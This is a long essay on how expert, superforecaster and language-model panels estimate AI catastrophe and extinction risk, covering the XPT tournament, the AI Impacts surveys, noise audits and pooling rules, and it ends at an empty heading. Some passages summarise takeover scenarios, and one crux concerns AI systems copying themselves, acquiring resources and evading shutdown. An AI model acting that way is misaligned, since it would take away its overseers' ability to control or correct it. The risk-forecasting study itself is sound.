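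Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*. Delphi groups were more accurate than averages of people who had not interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, and they cautioned that laboratory versions differ a good deal from the original. *When there is Confusion and Conflicts* describes the method's track record outside the laboratory as mixed, and adds that some authors blame poor results on faulty application, an explanation that could excuse almost any failure.

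The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a more recent variant, and the procedure above follows it closely. In the conservation study *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, participants gave estimates with upper and lower limits, discussed the group's results, and revised their answers. The organisers then averaged the second-round estimates to get the final one, without ever asking the group for a consensus. The procedure above differs mainly in keeping the first round as a result in its own right.

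The evidence on IDEA's accuracy is encouraging but comes largely from people who use or developed it. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by its developers, says that it has helped groups predict accurately which research findings will replicate. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues, cites early studies in which it did well relative to prediction markets, and other work in which sharing information improved Delphi-style forecasts. All this evidence comes from questions with checkable answers. It supports IDEA as a sensible default for AI risk, but it can't show that discussion improves estimates for 2100, where the facts that members could share are far less decisive.

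### Why errors in AI risk panels are alike

People who think about AI risk tend to get most of their arguments from the same few books, reports and forum posts, so panellists who have never met may still have learned the subject from the same author. Collecting first estimates privately stops panellists from influencing each other during the exercise, but it does not remove the effects of what they read beforehand.

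Recruitment adds to the problem. The largest tournament on existential risk found its experts by contacting university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on such risks, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has promoted concern about AI risk for years. Hadshar describes the superforecasters as a relatively small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

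Estimates also depend on who is willing to give them. Someone who finds the idea of AI catastrophe silly is unlikely to spend months estimating its probability. In the same tournament, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. If openness to strange ideas makes people more likely to stay and more likely to find the arguments for catastrophe convincing, those who remain will tend to give higher estimates for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

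Different communities can also make the same mistake. On questions that have since resolved, the tournament's participants underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

That tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, and 15 studied long-run risks in general. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce good consensus predictions.

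Over four stages, participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams from their own group, then exchanged arguments with the other group. They wrote detailed rationales, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts, because the outcomes would not be known in time.

The XPT drew its lines roughly where the Metaculus questions do, at the death of 10% of humanity for a catastrophe and a population below 5,000 for extinction. Hadshar gives the median estimates of the superforecasters and the AI experts:

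| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030 it is 200 times as high, though both medians are tiny.

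Even without knowing the outcome, we can prove that these numbers contain some error, because there is only one best-informed probability q of extinction by 2100. If q is about 1%, the experts are nearly three times too high and the superforecasters nearly three times too low. If q is higher or lower, one group is even further off. Independent errors would mostly cancel in a group of 88, and to a lesser degree in a group of 29, so a gap this large suggests that the members of at least one group shared an error, though we can't tell which group from these numbers.

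The teams' written reasons give some idea of why they disagreed. Those with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would gain little by pursuing them. Those with high estimates replied that AI could kill everyone in many ways, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once.

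Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' estimates of extinction risk. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure. This ratio is approximate because only some participants answered the survey, and its extinction question was looser than the tournament's.

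Karger and colleagues write in the journal version that it would be puzzling that four months of discussion moved neither group if the participants had been updating methodically on each other's evidence. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where an embarrassing result was less likely. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

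Some participants offered more mundane explanations. The groups exchanged views after months of work, when many people had run out of energy and posting in the forum was optional. One participant thought comment threads were a poor medium for complicated disagreements and wanted to set up calls. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. If they're right, the XPT shows less about whether good discussion can change estimates of AI risk than about how hard such discussion is to organise.

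### Why the two camps disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested some of these explanations with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts, and 11 who were concerned about it. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at about 25%.

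In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger gives four possible explanations. The groups might not have engaged properly with each other's arguments. They might have expected different things over the next few years, or over the longer run. Or they might have had different general views of the world, such as how fragile societies are and how well regulators respond to danger.

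Karger thinks the evidence counts against poor engagement as the reason the two groups hardly converged. Participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the project and, in his judgment, came to understand each other's arguments well. He acknowledges that a critic could still say they hadn't engaged well enough, but he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have made them agree.

Short-term expectations didn't explain the gap either. The organisers looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. The best one would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. One crux was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it about a 1% chance,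 and without it their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%.

Karger sees significant evidence for the two remaining explanations, which are disagreements about the longer run and differences in general worldview. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI systems would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics put the risk of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction and cases where AI halves the population and greatly reduces wellbeing. Most of the gap between 0.1% and 25% therefore seems to be about how soon AI will do great harm and which harms count. A panel that reports only its probability of extinction by 2100 would hide this agreement.

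It isn't unusual for adversarial collaborators to keep their opinions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars from many fields who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Those scholars could usually run a new experiment together, which people who disagree about forecasts for 2100 can't do. The journal article on the AI project is Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*.

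Discussion did not pull the panel together in the XPT or its successor, though social influence can do so in some settings, whether or not it makes the panel more accurate. The greater danger in this field may be that people within each camp come to agree before the exercise begins, which collecting answers privately cannot undo.

### Panels of language models

An organiser can easily add answers to a panel by putting the same question to one language model 30 times, and the answers will usually vary somewhat. Averaging them reduces the random variation between runs but leaves any mistake the model learned in training, because all 30 answers will contain it.

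Using models from different companies helps less than one would hope, since developers train on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The models an organiser would most want on the panel are therefore the least likely to correct each other.

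The 60% figure measures agreement on wrong answers to test questions, not the r in the formula for the effective number of forecasters. But if r for a group of models were 0.6, 30 of them would be equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters, and adding another 30 would barely change that number. Suppose a human forecaster is about as accurate as one of the models, and her errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with theirs. Averaging her answer equally with the models' average would raise the effective number to 2.0, a larger gain than adding the 30 extra models.

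An organiser can also run a Delphi exercise with copies of one model as the panel. Each copy gets a role, such as virologist, security engineer or sceptical economist, and reads the others' reasons between rounds. The roles can bring up considerations that a single answer would miss. But they don't add knowledge from outside the model's training, so there is no reason to expect the copies' errors to be independent. Their agreement after several rounds is therefore weak evidence for their answer.

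The reasons from such an exercise may be more useful than its probabilities, since human panellists can check the reasons for scenarios they overlooked. They should do so only after giving their own first estimates. If all 30 members of a panel consult the same chatbot before answering, they will share its errors however carefully the organiser keeps them apart.

Organisers can at least measure the correlation r for models on questions that resolved after the models' training ended, which is much quicker than building a record for human forecasters. Most such questions ask about the next few weeks or months. The correlation could be higher for questions about 2100, where there is little news to learn from and the models may all rely on the same few published estimates.

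## Measuring the noise in a panel's estimates

Once a panel has given its first estimates, the organiser can measure how far they scatter and look for the causes. The usual tool is a noise audit, in which several people judge the same cases separately. As the coin game showed, the organiser can't separate noise from information using the forecasts alone, so they have to vary things that have no bearing on the risk, such as the day or the phrasing, and see how much the answers change.

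### Working in log-odds

Most AI risk estimates lie below 10%, where a small gap in percentage points can be a large disagreement. The Brier score understates these disagreements. On average, it penalizes a forecaster the same amount for saying 0.1% when q is 1% as for saying 50.9% when q is 50%.

An organiser can avoid the problem by converting each probability to log-odds before measuring the scatter. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With logarithms to base 10, an estimate of 10% becomes about −1, 1% becomes about −2 and 0.1% becomes about −3, so one unit is a tenfold difference in odds. The gap between 0.1% and 1% is then as wide as the gap between 30% and 81%, which is a serious disagreement. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey with a gap of that size, in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would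 solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%.

An audit's findings depend on whether it measures variance in percentage points or log-odds. In the panel that answered 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%, the highest estimate accounts for three quarters of the variance in percentage points. If the lowest forecaster changed her answer from 0.1% to one in a billion, that variance would only rise from 228.2 to 228.6. In log-odds, her new answer would account for most of the variance.

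Because of that sensitivity, a few people who write "one in a billion" without much thought can dominate the results. An answer of 0% has no finite log-odds, so the organiser should ask anyone who answers 0% to give a small positive number instead. Reporting the quartiles also helps, because a few extreme answers hardly affect them.

### How to run the audit

The private first estimates already supply the simplest part of an audit, several judges answering the same question. The judges may disagree more than they expect. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task and got a wide range of dates. Yet of the 671 respondents who were asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

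Some weeks later, the organiser asks the same judges the same questions. As with the software developers who estimated the same task on two days, any change in a judge's answer is noise if she has learned nothing relevant in between. If the gap is too short, she may repeat her first answer from memory, and if it is too long, she may change her answer because of real news. About six weeks is a reasonable compromise. The organiser can also hide the repeated questions among new ones and ask each judge what she has learned since the first round.

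To test whether wording affects the estimates, the organiser splits the panel into random groups and gives each a different version of the question. Because the groups are random, they differ only by chance, so a gap between their estimates that is too large for chance must come from the wording. The versions should describe the same event, which is hard to ensure. Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts, which runs the surveys of AI researchers, checks for misreadings by asking test respondents to say aloud what they think the questions mean, according to its *FAQ*.

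Finally, the organiser can recruit a second panel in the same way and at the same time. The difference between the two panels' averages shows how much the result depends on who happened to take part. If the second panel answers a year later, the difference will also include the effect of that year's news.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three components. Level noise comes from some judges giving generally higher answers than others. Pattern noise comes from judges responding differently to particular questions, after allowing for their general levels. Occasion noise comes from one judge answering the same question differently at different times.

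Suppose Priya, Tomas and Wen estimate the chances of three events by 2100, then estimate them again six weeks later. Each cell shows the first estimate and then the second.

| Judge | AI catastrophe | Human extinction caused by AI | AI-run attack on power grids kills a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 5%, 2% | 2%, 0.5% | 0.2%, 0.5% |
| Tomas | 0.2%, 0.5% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 2%, 0.5% |
| Wen | 0.5%, 2% | 0.01%, 0.01% | 0.2%, 0.05% |

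Priya's and Tomas's first estimates for the power grids differed tenfold, but six weeks later they both said 0.5%. An organiser who asked only once would have reported a serious disagreement about infrastructure.

To find the three components, we convert the answers to log-odds, rounded to one decimal place, and average each judge's two answers.

| Judge | AI catastrophe | Extinction | Power grids | Judge's average |
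|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | −1.5 | −2.0 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
| Tomas | −2.5 | −3.0 | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| Wen | −2.0 | −4.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Question's average | −2.0 | −3.0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Level noise depends on the judges' averages. Priya's is 0.5 above the overall average, Tomas's equals it and Wen's is 0.5 below. The mean of the squared distances is (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.167.

Pattern noise is what remains in each cell after subtracting the question's average and the judge's usual deviation from it. Wen's answers are on average 0.5 below the panel's, and the extinction question averages −3.0, so we would expect −3.5 (0.03%) from her. She gave −4.0 (0.01%), which leaves −0.5. The remainder is 0.5 or −0.5 in six of the nine cells and zero in the other three, so the mean square is 6 × 0.25/9 = 0.167.

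Occasion noise depends on how far each answer lies from the judge's own average for that question. Priya's answers on catastrophe, 5% and 2%, are −1.3 and −1.7 in base-10 logs, each 0.2 away from her average of −1.5. The mean square of these distances over all 18 answers is 0.053.

The three components add up to 0.387, which is exactly the average variance of the answers to a question. Its square root is 0.62, so a typical answer differs from the question's average by a factor of about four in odds.

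These figures describe the 18 answers correctly, but they give a distorted idea of how other judges would answer on other days. Averaging two answers removes only half of the occasion noise, and much of the rest is counted as level or pattern noise. Analysis of variance, the standard correction, gives 0.13 for level noise, 0.32 for pattern noise and 0.11 for occasion noise. Three judges are still far too few for a precise estimate. If answers are roughly normal in log-odds, a standard deviation estimated from three people has a standard error of about 50%, against 13% for 30 people.

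The corrected components also predict how much a second panel should differ from the first. They add up to a variance of 0.55 for one judge's answer to one question, so the difference between the averages of two panels of 30 would have a standard deviation of 0.19, or a factor of about 1.6 in odds. A much larger gap would suggest that the organiser hadn't recruited the two panels in the same way.

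Of the three components, only occasion noise is certain to contain no information. Wen might give low answers because she is optimistic by temperament or because she knows something the other panelists don't, and her pattern of answers could also reflect either temperament or knowledge.

### Two questions about the same machines

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times with nearly the same questions, so its surveys amount to a large audit of how wording affects answers. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The results of the fourth round came out in September 2026.

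In each round, some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated the date of "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The researchers nevertheless put the second milestone decades later:

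| Survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 (1,714 answers) | 2116 (774 answers) | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016. The dates for 2024 come from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which reports that the survey's researchers still don't know why the gap is so large. The fourth survey shows the same pattern, though the gap has narrowed each time since 2022.

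Wording may not explain the whole gap between the answers. Grace and colleagues point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. Respondents to the question about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through specific jobs may have made full automation seem harder. To find out which difference matters, an organiser has to change one at a time.

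The response format allows a cleaner comparison. Grace and colleagues gave a random half of respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the year when each would apply. They gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first format gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second gave a 50% chance within 34 years. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

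### The extinction question in several wordings

AI Impacts also varied the cause or the deadline in its question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Wording | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 answers) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 answers) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 answers) |
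| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 answers) |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second wording describes a narrower event than the first. It should get a lower probability, but it got a higher one in both years. The two means for 2023 differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning loss of control probably made the outcome easier to imagine by bringing a particular scenario to mind.

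The repeated wordings also show that a large group's answer can stay stable even when its members disagree. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for the first wording moved by half a percentage point and the median stayed at 5%, though the standard deviation of individual answers was above 20 points in both years.

In the 2024 survey, the median for the first wording doubled to 10%. Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3%, only about two points higher than the year before. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when opinion has shifted only slightly. The 1,489 pooled answers to all three wordings had a mean of 18.2%.

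AI Impacts argues that a median of at least 5% is robust across the variants, which is true, but the means vary more. The project also asked nearly everyone to divide 100% among several long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, ranging from good to bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9.0% in 2023, about half of what people said when asked only about extinction or disempowerment. Having to assign probability to good outcomes too may have lowered their estimates for bad ones.

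### Percentages against "1 in X"

The XPT's organisers found much larger effects when they surveyed the public. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a blog essay, quotes their report at length. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance.

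| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, or 5.8 units of log-odds. In percentage points, it fell by only 2.

The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the drop. titotal attributes it to anchoring, the tendency to stay near whatever number comes to mind first. Lightning and the phrase "1 in" bring lottery odds to mind. Percentages may push estimates up, because people rarely use them for chances below 1% in everyday life. titotal also describes an imaginary friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a caldera-forming eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks 1% would sound overconfident,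 so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

These results don't show which format is closer to the truth. The public survey suggests that many respondents had no fixed number in mind and came up with one using the materials in front of them. Grace and colleagues think a similar effect might apply to their AI researchers to some degree, though expertise and quantitative training might protect them from it.

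### How a fixed design turns noise into bias

Wording effects show up in an audit only if the organiser varies the wording. If everyone answers the same version, the effect of its wording becomes a bias that averaging can't remove.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that the reasonable wordings of a question shift answers by amounts with a variance of w², and that the judges' own errors are independent with a variance of s². If n judges answer and the organiser divides them equally among k wordings, the error of the panel's average has a variance of

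w²/k + s²/n.

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. If w is 0.5 and s is 0.6 in log-odds, thirty judges with one wording give a variance of 0.25 + 0.012 = 0.262. A thousand judges with one wording reduce it only to 0.250, while thirty judges with four wordings reduce it to 0.0625 + 0.012 = 0.075.

The panel with four wordings is more accurate than the panel with one, but its answers are more spread out. Their standard deviation is about 0.74, compared with about 0.60 for the single wording, because wording effects add to the spread only when the wording varies. An organiser who judged designs by how closely people agreed would choose the single wording.

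The same thing happens with anything else the organiser holds constant. If all the judges answer in the week after an alarming incident, their shared mood becomes a bias, whereas spreading the answers over two months would turn part of it into occasion noise. Question order, examples, answer format and recruitment work the same way. Portfolio notes that the 2024 survey probably underrepresented researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

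A critic of the AI Impacts surveys could therefore accept the evidence from the varied wordings and still distrust the result. The Scientific American opinion piece *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed its extinction question. AI Impacts replies to such worries that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that half of the respondents answered about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction. These precautions are sensible, but all three extinction wordings put extinction and disempowerment into one phrase and asked for a probability without examples of rare events, so comparing them can't reveal an effect that all three share. Giving a random half of the researchers the "1-in-X" format would test one such effect directly.

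### When disagreement is not noise

Two judges may disagree for reasons other than chance. One may have evidence that the other lacks, or they may have different models of how the world works. A historian and an economist who have read the same papers may disagree about whether societies recover from large shocks, and so about how likely a catastrophe is to lead to extinction.

Differences by background are harder to classify as noise. Grace and colleagues found that respondents whose undergraduate education was in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest did. That difference might reflect what people in each region know about AI development, or only the general mood where they learned the subject.

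A practical test is whether the difference between two judges remains after they exchange reasons. The test is worth running only on gaps too large to be occasion noise. In the invented audit, two answers by the same judge to the same question differ by a standard deviation of 0.46 orders of magnitude. Priya's and Wen's first answers about extinction, 2% and 0.01%, are 2.3 orders of magnitude apart, which is five times as large. After they exchange reasons and give second estimates, the organiser asks each of them what, if anything, changed her mind.

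If Priya discovers that she had counted permanent disempowerment as extinction and drops to 0.1%, most of the gap was noise from a misreading. If Wen learns of test results she had never heard of and raises her estimate, part of the gap came from a difference in information. If Wen moves towards Priya but can't name a reason, she may have given in, and the organiser should rely on her first answer.

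They may also understand each other perfectly and still keep their estimates. Wen may share the XPT sceptics' view that people in remote places would be very hard to kill, while Priya thinks that an AI system in control of the world would have decades to find them. This is a disagreement between their models of the risk, and the organiser should report both estimates and the reason they differ.

A difference that remains after people exchange reasons is not an accident, but it may still come from an error, and the gap between the XPT's superforecasters and experts must come from one. The test also depends on people reading each other's reasons carefully, since those who skim will keep their misreadings.

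IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Delphi study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths. With the answers from every round, an organiser could calculate how widely the estimates for each risk were spread before and after the experts exchanged views. If the spread fell sharply for one risk, the organiser would have reason to read the experts' explanations and find out whether they had corrected misreadings, shared evidence or simply conformed.

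## Combining estimates into one number

Pooling combines several probabilities into one using a fixed rule. An organiser should still publish every answer, but someone who has to set a budget or draft a law usually needs one number. Common rules give numbers that differ by a factor of five for the panel that answered 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%.

### Five answers, five pools

The mean of the five answers is 10.6%, and the median is 2%. For the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each answer to log-odds, averages them and converts the average back to a probability. In natural logarithms, the five log-odds are −6.91, −4.60, −3.89, −2.20 and −0.41. Their average is −3.60, which corresponds to odds of 0.027 to 1, or a probability of 2.7%.

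Two other rules give numbers in between. The probit average follows the same steps on the probit scale, and a trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest answers before averaging. The last two columns of the table show what happens if one member changes her mind.

| Rule | Pooled estimate | If the lowest answer falls to one in a billion | If the highest answer rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.6% | 10.6% | 20.6% |
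| Trimmed mean | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Probit average | 3.6% | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.7% | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If one of five members says 40%, the mean can't fall below 8%, however low the other estimates are. The geometric mean of odds is instead sensitive to very low estimates, and a single answer of one in a billion can cut it by a factor of fifteen. The median resists both kinds of outlier, but only because it ignores how far away the other four answers are.

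The rules disagree this much because the probabilities are small and far apart. They differ less in an example from Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, where a meteorologist's three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The mean is 35% and the geometric mean of odds is 31%, so a governor would probably make the same decision with either number.

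### The gain that needs no outcome

Pooling brings a gain that we can prove without knowing what happens. The error equation split the panel's squared error around q into a bias term and a noise term. The same algebra works if we replace q with the outcome Y, which is 1 or 0. With m for the mean forecast,

average of (pⱼ − Y)² = (m − Y)² + average of (pⱼ − m)².

The left side is the members' average Brier score, and (m − Y)² is the Brier score of the mean. The last term is the variance of the forecasts, which doesn't depend on Y. So the mean's score is better than the members' average score by exactly the variance of their forecasts, whether or not the event happens.

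Under the log score too, the geometric mean of odds never scores worse than the members' average. Let A be the geometric mean of the five probabilities, here 0.0240, and let B be the geometric mean of the five values of 1 − p, here 0.8785. The pool's odds are A/B, so its probability is A/(A + B). If the event happens, the pool's log score is ln A − ln(A + B), and the members' average is ln A. If it doesn't happen, the pool's score is ln B − ln(A + B), and the members' average is ln B. The pool's gain over the average is −ln(A + B) in both cases. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the two arithmetic means add up to 1, so A + B is at most 1 and the gain can't be negative.

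| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Members' average Brier score | 0.0341 | 0.8217 |
| Brier score of the mean | 0.0113 | 0.7989 |
| Gain | 0.0228 | 0.0228 |
| Members' average log score | −0.1295 | −3.7288 |
| Log score of the geometric mean of odds | −0.0270 | −3.6263 |
| Gain | 0.1025 | 0.1025 |

Few results about questions that can never be checked are as secure as the gain from combining estimates, though repairing inconsistent estimates brings a similar guarantee. The gain remains even if the panel is biased or its members all copied from one report, but copying shrinks it by making their answers more alike.

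However, a large gain doesn't mean the pool is good. If the 40% forecaster moves to 90%, the variance rises from 0.023 to 0.122, and so does the gain. But if no catastrophe happens, the pool's Brier score worsens from 0.011 to 0.043. The gain grows because the average member's score worsens even more.

### Each scoring rule has its own pool

The guarantee depends on using a pooling method that suits the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the geometric mean of odds does worse than the average member if the catastrophe happens (0.947 against 0.822, where lower is better). Under the log score, the mean beats the average member whether or not the catastrophe happens, but by only 0.017 if it doesn't.

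Neyman and Roughgarden proved that every proper scoring rule (every rule that rewards honest reporting) has a matching pool, subject to a technical condition that always holds for yes-or-no questions if the rule is continuous. Count higher scores as better, and let g(p) be the score a forecaster gets if the event happens minus the score she gets if it doesn't. The matching pool is the probability p* whose g equals the average of the members' g:

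g(p*) = average of g(pⱼ).

For the Brier score with its sign reversed, g(p) = −(1 − p)² + p² = 2p − 1, so averaging g means averaging the probabilities. For the log score, g(p) = ln p − ln(1 − p), the log-odds, so averaging g means taking the geometric mean of the odds.

The proof is short:

1. The pool's gain over the average member if the event happens, minus its gain if it doesn't, is g(p*) minus the average of g(pⱼ). By the definition of p*, that is zero, so the gain is the same in both futures.
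2. Suppose the true probability were p*. Under a proper rule, reporting p* would then score at least as well on average as any member's report. So the average gain can't be negative, and since the gain is the same in both futures, neither can the gain itself. It is zero only if all the members agree.
3. Suppose another forecast did at least as well as p* in both futures. It would then also do at least as well on average if the true probability were p*, which a proper rule forbids. So every other pool gains less than p* in at least one future.

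The theorem also covers panels whose members have unequal weights, provided the organiser fixes the weights in advance. It doesn't determine what the weights should be. Neyman and Roughgarden show how to learn good weights from repeated forecasts, but their method needs the outcome of each question before it adjusts the weights for the next.

They describe the choice of scoring rule as a value judgement about which errors matter. An organiser who prefers logarithmic rules for existential risk, as Karger and colleagues do, therefore has a reason to pool by the geometric mean of odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that averaging probabilities is far more common in practice than this logarithmic method, and cites research in which the logarithmic method often does better.

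The theorem also implies that panels can cheat. If an organiser pays every member by the same proper scoring rule, the members can meet beforehand, combine their estimates using the pooling method that matches the rule, and all report the result. This raises their total payment whatever the outcome, and the organiser receives five identical answers that look like independent agreement.

### What the guarantee leaves open

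The proof shows that the pool scores at least as well as a randomly picked member does on average, not that it beats most members. If no catastrophe happens, four of the five members get a better Brier score than the mean forecast, which beats the members' average score only because the 40% forecaster does so badly. If the catastrophe happens, the mean forecast beats those four, but the 40% forecaster scores far better. In either case, the organiser would have done better to follow the right member, but she didn't know who that was.

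The proof also doesn't show that one pool is better than another. Under the Brier score, the pool closer to q has the better expected score. The median is 2% and the mean is 10.6%, so the mean does better if q is above their midpoint of 6.3%, and the median does better if q is below it. Under the log score, the crossover is at about 5.2%.

A common reason for preferring the median, that a few alarmists drag the mean upwards, is good only if the alarmists are wrong. Anyone who picks the median for this panel is therefore assuming that q is less than about 6%. That may be sensible, but the five answers can't show whether it is true. An organiser can at least choose the rule before she sees the answers, so that she can't pick the one whose result she prefers.

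### What each rule takes for granted

Each rule is right under some assumption about why the members disagree. Suppose exactly one of the five has the right probability and the organiser has no idea which one. Each member then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so by the laws of probability the combined estimate is the mean, 10.6%.

Suppose everyone is estimating the same probability q, and their errors are as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten. If q is 1%, two typical members will say 0.1% and 9.2%. The mean of these is 4.6%, far too high, while the geometric mean of their odds gives exactly 1%. When probabilities are small, noise that is symmetric in log-odds biases the mean upward.

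The rules also differ in whether the order of updating and pooling matters. Suppose the panel learns of an incident that is five times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a world that isn't. Everyone should multiply their odds by five. With the geometric mean of odds, the result is 12% whether the members update before pooling or the organiser updates the pool afterwards. With the mean, updating first gives 25% and pooling first gives 37%.

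When the organiser asks about several events, the mean has the advantage that the pooled estimates still add up to the pooled total. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to extinction from AI and 9% to extinction from other causes, and another gives 9% and 1%, so both put the total at 10%. If the organiser pools each cause separately, the means are 5% each, which add up to 10%. The geometric means of odds are about 3.1% each, which add up to only about 6.1%.

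### How pooling rules did on resolved questions

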